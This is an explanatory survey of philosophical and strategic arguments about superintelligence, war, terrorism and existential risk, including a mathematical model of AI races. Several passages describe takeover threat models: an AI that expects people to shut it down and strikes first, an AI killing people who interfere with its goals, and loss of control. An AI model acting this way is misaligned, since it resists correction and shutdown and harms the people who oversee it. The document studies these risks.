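# Superintelligence, war and terrorism as existential risks: the philosophical arguments

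## What superintelligence, war and terrorism mean in these arguments

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all mental work. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have asked whether it could bring about an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its future potential. Most of them had in mind a machine that escapes its makers' control. A smaller body of work, now written by both philosophers and scholars of international relations, deals with violence. It covers whether states might go to war over who gets superintelligence first, whether terrorists or rulers could use it to kill or dominate on a new scale, and whether people and AI systems could fight each other.

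### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in nearly all cognitive work. A single AGI could, for example, draft a merger contract as well as a leading lawyer and plan an experiment as well as a leading chemist. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a narrow system because it can do nothing else.

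Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are more demanding than others. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, borrow one that requires only that a system apply the same core set of cognitive resources to a wide range of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also require that it match the best people at most of those tasks. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, which may partly explain why a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived while others expect to wait decades.

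Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AGI could do the work of a good weapons scientist, but a superintelligence could solve in a week problems that a whole weapons laboratory had failed to solve in a generation. It would have the same advantage in diplomacy, finance and computer hacking. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

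Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the arguments for catastrophe depend on a machine's skill at the tasks that bring power, and they think "supercapability" would be a better word than "superintelligence". The machine need not be conscious, have humanlike desires or have more of a single faculty of "intelligence", though readers tend to read these into the definition. They add that software is easy to copy, so AI systems could also gain power through numbers. A state that ran a million copies of an AI system with a competent hacker's skills would alarm its neighbours even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

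### The intelligence explosion

Many of these authors think that superintelligence, if it comes, could come soon after AGI. They rely on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 and that Vold and Harris retell. Suppose people build a machine that surpasses them in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is a better designer than the people who built it and can therefore design something better than itself. The same holds for each successor. The philosopher David Chalmers added in 2010 that each generation must also use its ability, which it might not do. Bostrom argued that the process could begin with a less capable machine, a "seed AI" that can improve its own architecture but does not yet surpass people in general.

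A made-up calculation shows how fast an intelligence explosion could be. If a laboratory's human staff needed 12 months to build one generation of AI, and each generation then built the next in half the time, the steps would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. These times never add up to more than 24 months, so every generation would arrive within two years of the start. Physical limits would end the series at some point, but the weaker point in the calculation is the assumption that all steps are equally hard. If each step were twice as hard as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the doubled speed, every generation would take 12 months, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris list diminishing returns among the things that could prevent one.

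Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop that extends beyond a single machine. AI helps engineers write better AI software, design better chips and manufacture more of them, and each success attracts more investment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" in this broad sense, for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. This broad version is much easier to observe than Good's, and a modest amount of it can occur without an explosion.

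How fast superintelligence develops matters as much for questions of war as whether it develops at all. Governments could watch each other, adapt and bargain if it took thirty years to develop from AGI, but if it took one year, the leading country might be too far ahead to catch before the others had agreed on what was happening.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. A state would have one if its AI could find and disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons in one afternoon, because it could then dictate terms to everyone. A state whose AI gave it better drones and a faster-growing economy would be ahead, perhaps far ahead, but its advantage would not be decisive, because its rivals could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

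The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself. Vold and Harris use the phrase more loosely, for an AI that performs well above human level in some relevant domain. That sense is too weak for the arguments about war, because a government would not start a war over a rival's excellent chess program, for example. It might start one if it believed that a rival was about to become unstoppable, whether or not the belief was true. Several authors doubt that it would be true.

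### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where people deliberately use a system for bad ends. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's attack. They proposed a third category, structural risks, where a technology changes people's circumstances so that even competent and well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

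Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause it, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed states that mainly wanted to defend themselves towards war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if this reading is right, they contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. A danger is therefore structural if replacing one reckless person with a careful one would leave it about as great.

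Terrorism aided by AI falls under misuse, and so does a ruler's use of AI to conquer or oppress. War between states belongs mostly under structure. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example, AI makes it possible to track submarines and missile launchers that are now safe from attack. Governments might then fear losing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and might escalate first in a crisis, even if they wanted only to defend themselves and no AI system took part in the fighting. Vold and Harris organize their chapter the same way, with loss of control under accidents, racing and nuclear instability under structure, and malicious actors under misuse.

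War between people and AI systems fits less neatly. It would start from something like an accident, since the system would have goals that its makers did not intend. But the reason for fighting could still be structural. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might fear that the AI will become more powerful than they are, while the AI expects people to shut it down. Each side then has an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

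The groups also overlap in smaller cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Many accidents have structural causes like this one. For that reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the idea, argues that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes would have vague boundaries. The division is most useful for choosing remedies. Keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists does nothing to reduce fear between two governments, and better engineering does little if competition rewards engineers who skip it.

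### Preventive war, pre-emptive war and the parties to a conflict

Scholars of war distinguish "pre-emptive" from "preventive" war, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A state fights a pre-emptive war when it thinks an enemy is about to attack and tries to strike first, as it might if satellites showed the enemy fuelling its missiles. In a preventive war, no attack is imminent, but the state fears a future shift of power. Bombing a rival's data centres today because AI might make the rival invincible in three years would be preventive.

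AI could make both pre-emptive and preventive war more likely. The fear of losing hidden submarines creates pressure to pre-empt in a crisis. The fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage is a motive for preventive war, and Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war from that motive in the past. Preparations for a preventive war can also lead to a pre-emptive one, because a target that notices them has grounds to strike first.

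Threats of retaliation can restrain states because states have territory, armed forces and cities to lose. Non-state actors include terrorist groups, cults, lone attackers and the companies that build AI. They are not necessarily weak, and some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that a non-state actor who reached superintelligence first might take over the world.

Terrorism usually means violence, mostly by non-state actors, that aims to spread fear for a political end. The arguments about superintelligence use the word more broadly, to include attackers with no political demands. One example is the omnicidal agent, a person or group that would kill all of humanity if it could. Such people are rare, but the threat of retaliation does not deter those who want everyone dead, including themselves.

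### Who makes the arguments

Bostrom's writings, from a 2002 paper on existential risks to *Superintelligence*, supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. Bales and colleagues observe that philosophers have shaped the debate from the start, because it depends on questions in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. For a long time, violence between people was a minor topic. Vold and Harris devote most of their chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* to loss of control, because they think AI races and AI weapons resemble dangers already familiar from other technologies. Bales and colleagues set misuse aside altogether. The philosopher Émile Torres was an exception, and wrote about the kinds of people who might want to destroy the world if they had the means. Scholars of international relations wrote about AI and war but, as Rendall and colleagues complain, concentrated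 on narrow AI.

Since 2024, a small group has worked to fill this gap. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a separate case against racing, and asked whether AI that obeys its users is easier to misuse because it obeys them. Simon Goldstein applied theories about the causes of war between states to a possible war between humanity and AI. Matthew Rendall then joined Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to bring the problem to students of international relations.

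### How near such systems seemed in late 2026

Forecasts in late 2026 ranged from months to decades. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a person, and its original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks within the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central to the work.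 According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR also found that the pace of AI development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. The same article quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027, and METR's Ajeya Cotra as expecting that systems resulting from such an explosion could easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict. Even among people with such fears, the consensus was that the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replied that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show far less capable systems than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, produced much later dates, with an even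 chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey predates all the measurements above, and estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since.

### Routes from superintelligence to catastrophe

The literature describes six main routes:

- States or companies that want to reach superintelligence first neglect safety, and one of them loses control of the system it builds.
- A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage starts a preventive war, which may turn nuclear.
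- AI that can find hidden nuclear forces, or the mere suspicion that it can, undermines second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike) and tempts governments to fire early in a crisis.
- Terrorists or a lone attacker use AI to make a weapon, such as a new pathogen, that they could not have made without it.
- A ruler with an obedient superintelligence conquers other countries or makes a tyranny at home permanent.
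- People and AI systems with conflicting goals go to war because neither side can trust the other to leave it in peace.

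## When a war or an attack would be an existential catastrophe

All six routes could end in death or oppression on an enormous scale, but the result would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity could never recover from it. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, but ten years after it ended, the world's population was larger than before it began.

### Bostrom's definition

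Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one). People can recover from an "endurable" danger or find ways of coping with it. A "terminal" danger kills them or cripples them for good, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. The two scales give six boxes:

| | Personal | Local | Global |
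|---|---|---|---|
| Endurable | Theft of a car | Recession in one country | Thinning of the ozone layer |
| Terminal | Fatal car crash | Genocide | Existential risk |

An existential risk is therefore one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 version, which Vold and Harris summarise, Bostrom called the second scale "severity" and extended the first to cover all or nearly all future generations.

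Bostrom placed several wars on this grid. A world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would both be endurable. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit but not for humanity. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been terminal for everyone.

A war or an attack would be an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone, destroyed civilisation so thoroughly that the survivors never rebuilt it, or left everyone under a tyranny that never ended. Such a tyranny might arise if the winner of a race to superintelligence used the superintelligence to rule permanently. Bostrom's ten-year Reich would become an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, even if it were no more cruel on any given day.

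Other authors define existential risk differently. Vold and Harris found only one writer who limits it to extinction. Some include any collapse of global civilisation, and others include suffering on an astronomical scale. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Bostrom's definition could include such a case if the arrangement were permanent and prevented humanity from achieving most of what it could have.

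Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary. Cappelen and his co-authors use the word for millions of deaths or more, while Leonard Dung reserves "catastrophic" for 100 million deaths or something morally equivalent. A war that killed 20 million people would be a catastrophe only by the lower threshold, and would fall far short of an existential one by any of these definitions.

*Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this way of thinking, argues in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom set the bar unnecessarily high and so pushed the worst violence in history into a lesser category. Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and the grid classifies genocide as terminal for its victims. But he also called the world wars "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, so the critics have some reason to complain. His definition tests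 whether humanity could recover, so it is a poor guide to how much a war would matter to the people in it.

### Why nuclear war would probably leave survivors

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes direct from indirect risks of extinction. A direct risk kills everyone, so it must reach everyone. A poison could do this by filling the atmosphere, a disease by travelling with the people it infects, and a hostile person or machine by hunting down survivors. An indirect risk leaves some people alive but takes away something they need to survive in the long run, such as a climate in which crops grow or the ability to cope with the next disaster.

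Nuclear war is mainly an indirect existential risk. The explosions would kill people in and around the targets, but humanity would die out only if several other things also happened. Burning cities would have to send enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun for years, causing a nuclear winter. Harvests would then have to fail so widely that famine reached even remote and well-supplied places. Finally, the remaining people would have to be too few, too scattered or too poorly equipped to keep having and feeding children.

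Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how far it would spread. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports one team's estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Another team expects less soot, spread less widely, and milder consequences. Even a war that killed 5 billion people would leave perhaps 3 billion alive. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites estimates that the smallest population that could sustain the species is between 150 and 40,000 people. The upper figure is one in every 200,000 people alive today, though the survivors would have to live close enough together to form families.

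Geography also makes extinction less likely. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global disasters, found no place resilient to all of them, but Australia did well across the widest range. Even Australia would need trade to continue, which a nuclear war might prevent. Nuclear stockpiles have also shrunk, from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. For such reasons, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and Vold and Harris report that experts think the probability of extinction from nuclear war is relatively low.

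Even if a nuclear war would probably not be an existential catastrophe, it could be one. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the climatic effects were poorly understood and that future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. He added that people reduced to Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than other animals. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe a proxy war that turns nuclear and destroys civilisation. The survivors never recover, and they are eventually killed by a disaster that an advanced society could easily have prevented. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors regard the chance that a collapse would be permanent as an open question. Most of the uncertainty about nuclear war as an existential risk comes from this question, since nobody has seen a global industrial civilisation try to rebuild itself.

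Their formula makes it possible to compare a likely war with an unlikely plague. The chance of extinction from any one danger is

*p = c × g × e*,

where *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Suppose that nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening, a 50% chance of becoming global if it does, and a 1% chance of ending in extinction after that. Multiplied together, these give 0.1%. An engineered pandemic with only a 1% chance of starting, the same 50% chance of becoming global and a 20% chance of then killing everyone would also come to 0.1%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a danger's frequency says little about its chance of ending humanity.

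### Whether AI could be more than an indirect risk

Vold and Harris conclude that AI races and the use of AI as a weapon are at most indirect existential risks. Their case about races is strong. A laboratory's neglect of safety does not itself kill anyone, but it makes loss of control more likely. A war between competitors might not involve AI, and Vold and Harris leave open whether it would be bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. AI that weakens nuclear deterrence could help start a nuclear war, which would itself threaten extinction mainly through its after-effects.

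When Vold and Harris turn to weapons, however, they use "indirect" in another way. If a person gets an AI system to invent a deadly airborne virus, for example, they call the existential risk indirect because AI would be just one link in the causal chain. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors classify an engineered pandemic released by terrorists as a direct risk, because infected people could carry the virus everywhere. The two classifications are compatible, because Vold and Harris are describing AI's role in causing the deaths, while Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors are describing how the virus would reach everyone. But a reader could easily take "indirect" to mean that humanity would have a second chance. After a nuclear war, governments would have months or years to ration food and plant hardier crops. A virus that spread silently for weeks before anyone fell ill might not leave time to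 respond, however small a part AI had played in making it.

Whether a war would be an existential catastrophe also depends on which weapons the warring states have. Bostrom considered bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and could destroy the biosphere. He reported an argument that two rivals with this technology would have stronger incentives to arm and to strike first than nuclear powers had. Nobody has built such machines, and it may be impossible to do so. But a superintelligence is, by definition, far better than people at designing things, so the limits of nuclear weapons are weak evidence of how destructive a war fought with its inventions would be.

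Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors count an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals as another direct risk, because it could search for survivors. Vold and Harris reply that such deliberate, malicious decisions would seem to require something like consciousness or strong intentionality, which many experts think AI is far from having. That requirement is too strong, because a chess program blocks its opponent's threats without being conscious, and an AI system that treated people as obstacles would need the same kind of planning with far greater reach. Whether such a system is likely is a separate question. Vold and Harris are therefore right about races and nuclear war, but engineered pandemics and hostile AI systems could threaten extinction directly.

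### Great-power war as a risk factor

A war can also endanger humanity's future without coming close to killing everyone. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, just as smoking raises the chance of heart disease.

Suppose that the existential risk over the next century would be 10% without a great-power war and 20% with one, and that the chance of such a war is 30%. The overall risk is then

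(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 7% + 6% = 13%.

The possibility of war adds 3 percentage points, even if war almost never kills everyone. Halving the chance of war would bring the total down to 11.5%. These figures are again invented, and the calculation works only if war causes the whole difference between 10% and 20%. If distrust between governments caused both the war and, for example, reckless AI development, then preventing the war without reducing the distrust would lower the risk by less than calculated.

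War could raise the other risks. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors observe that even regional wars can hinder the global cooperation that many defences depend on. Two disasters in quick succession might also cause extinction when neither would alone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a nuclear war so damaging that the survivors could not organise a mission to divert an asteroid. Governments at war might also deploy untested AI systems, and would find it much harder to agree on limits for AI.

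In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Ord published an estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years was about one in six (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins). Unaligned AI made up most of this, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. Ord said these figures showed only the right order of magnitude. A risk factor such as war makes dangers like these more likely, so adding a separate figure for that effect would count part of the risk twice.

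### Catastrophe by accumulation

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this description leaves out "accumulative" catastrophes, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's institutions over years, until a shock it could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

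Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and household devices have given criminals a way into power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe official information refuse to cooperate with attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

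In Kasirzadeh's scenario, war comes late, when the breakdown causes it, and it then makes the breakdown worse. The scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and no single decision leads to the catastrophe. In the usual stories about superintelligence and war, by contrast, one government strikes because of what a rival is about to build.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has survived past collapses of civilisations by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one. The example given is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario ends with the potential for irreversible collapse but does not explain what would prevent people from rebuilding.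 ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also stress how disasters can combine, but they call total extinction "a very high bar" even for several at once. Accumulation is therefore better supported as an account of how societies become fragile than as a complete route to an existential catastrophe.

The idea does change what governments would watch for. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that track damage in separate sectors and share their findings. A government that looked only for a rogue superintelligence could miss every stage of the 2040 scenario before the blackouts.

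### Why the last one per cent might matter most

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would expect the greater difference to be between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second war destroys everything that later generations would have had.

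The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Torres cites, estimated that if humanity lasts another 10 million years at a steady population, and people live for 100 years on average, there could be 500 trillion people still to come. A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would kill about 7.9 billion. Killing the remaining 80 million as well would add only 1% of the population to the death toll, but it would also prevent the 500 trillion future people from being born.

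Torres separates two things that this comparison runs together. "Going Extinct" is the process by which people die out, with whatever suffering it involves, and "Being Extinct" is the condition of there being no people afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Philosophers disagree about whether being extinct adds anything:

- On *equivalence views*, it adds nothing. Extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens. If everyone freely decided to have no children, nothing bad would have occurred.
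- On *further-loss views*, it adds a great deal, because future happiness would be lost, or art, science and unfinished human projects. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick accordingly called a universal refusal to have children the greatest of conceivable crimes.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, an empty world would be better than one with people in it, because of the suffering in human life or the damage people do to nature. Most who hold such views still condemn killing people to bring it about.

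Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, but still thinks we should work hard to prevent extinction by superintelligence. More than 8 billion people would die. They might also suffer in a way that the victims of other disasters do not, because nobody could comfort them with the thought that the world would go on.

The choice between these views affects which wars and attacks deserve the most effort to prevent. A 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, but from which humanity recovers, carries an expected 50 million deaths. A 0.01% chance of a plague that kills all 8 billion people carries an expected 800,000. An equivalence theorist who counts deaths should therefore worry roughly sixty times as much about the war. With Sagan's figure, the plague also carries an expected loss of 50 billion future lives, so a further-loss theorist who counts those lives should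 worry far more about the plague. Nuclear war matters on both views, but the claim that extinction deserves priority far out of proportion to its death toll depends on the premise that further losses count, which many people have not accepted.

Superintelligence complicates the question of who counts as human. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, an AI system that killed every member of our species and survived could itself be "humanity", and human extinction would not have happened. Other philosophers include non-biological descendants only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. People who agree that humanity must survive a war with AI could therefore disagree about whether it had survived.

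### Whether anyone can measure these risks

A common objection to all such arguments is that their probabilities are guesses. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but they have no record of human extinctions. Vold and Harris say that estimates of these risks are subjective and that nobody can verify them empirically. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say the risks are hard to estimate because some dangers are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several may interact in ways too complex to calculate. They see an element of guesswork in Ord's figures and report criticism that his estimate for engineered pandemics is too high.

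The problem is much smaller for natural dangers. One group used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, or for a war over it.

Bostrom answered that people must act on the best estimates they have. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom argued that there was a risk given what people knew at the time, and that they had to decide on that basis. They would have had to decide even if they had refused to name a probability.

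Another answer is to break the question into smaller ones. Cappelen and his co-authors list four things that could save humanity from AI: technical limits on its power, a ban, AI goals that are compatible with human survival, or reliable detection and shutdown of dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but the result is very sensitive to them. Reasonable people could also defend a 25% chance of failure at each stage, which gives 0.4%, or a 75% chance, which gives 32%.

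Some comparisons hold even when the estimates of total risk are wrong. If the risks in the example of great-power war were 1% and 2% instead of 10% and 20%, the total would fall from 13% to 1.3%, but war would still be responsible for about 23% of it. An adviser who had no idea whether the overall risk was 1% or 10% could therefore have good reason to think that preventing a great-power war would reduce it substantially. The adviser would still need reasons to believe that war roughly doubles the risk, and these come more from history and strategy than from statistics.

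### Whether extinction stories crowd out other threats

*On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that people may worry about it too much. It applies the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to events. Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, is a charismatic threat because its story is vivid and spreads easily. According to the psychologist Elke Weber, people have a "finite pool of worry", so fear of something like Skynet may leave too little worry for climate change, which makes a duller story.

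People could overestimate a danger for the reason the argument gives, but a vivid danger can also be large, and people would still have to divide their pool of worry according to the evidence. Some work, such as building food reserves and improving cooperation between governments, would help after a nuclear war, a pandemic or a climate disaster, although money and political attention spent on controlling AI chips do little for the climate. Skynet may also distort people's view of AI itself, because a film about a machine that hates people draws attention away from frightened governments, which could start a war over superintelligence before anyone had built it.

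Stories of extinction could also help to start such a war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Bostrom and others have raised the concern that such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive military action or authoritarian rule. Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI project has a 5% chance of ending humanity. If it counts Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the expected loss is 25 trillion lives, and a war that kills 50 million to stop the project seems a much smaller loss. The government would also have to count the chance that the war turns nuclear or fails to stop the project, and the chance that the 5% estimate is wrong.

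## How competition can make developers accept more danger

A government that fears a rival's AI project can speed up its own by spending less time on safety. Companies face the same temptation. If every competitor does this, together they may create a danger of losing control of AI that none of them would have chosen alone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

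Suppose a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.6. A weaker rival with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 10% if the stronger team had won.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

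Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace enmity in this sense to two sources. One is existing rivalry. To get the atomic bomb before Germany, the United States took risks that it would presumably not have taken to get it before Britain. The other is how much a state stands to lose if its competitor wins. A state would not take many risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, even if its competitor were a bitter enemy. But if governments believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enmity could be high even between states on fairly good terms.

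### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta). It would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the laggard can overtake it by being less careful. To do so, the laggard must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It therefore has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
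- It can just overtake the leader, with a safety level a hair below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ.

The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest level that satisfies this condition:

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

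This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, but it is bad for both. At an enmity of 0.5, if both teams chose complete safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect a payoff of nearly 0.8, so an agreement to be careful would not last unless something enforced it.

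### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. The first was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Capabilities in the model are spread evenly between 0 and a number µ (mu). The larger µ is, the more the outcome depends on differences in capability and the less a team gains by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

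| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Nobody can measure µ for real AI projects, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are known, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the best two, and the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. With µ at 2, the average gap is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. More teams don't increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

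Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a clear reason to gamble, while a team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a gamble would help. Letting teams learn about each other as well doesn't always add danger. In the last row, where enmity is lower, full publicity is safer than private knowledge. AI developers in 2026 knew far more about their position than those of 2013, partly because evaluators such as METR published measurements of leading models. In this model, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous than it was under ignorance.

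### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a probability that depends on "decisiveness", or how reliably a small advantage in performance leads to victory. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival has a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and an 88% chance at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, their formula for the leader's safety becomes Δ/*e* again.

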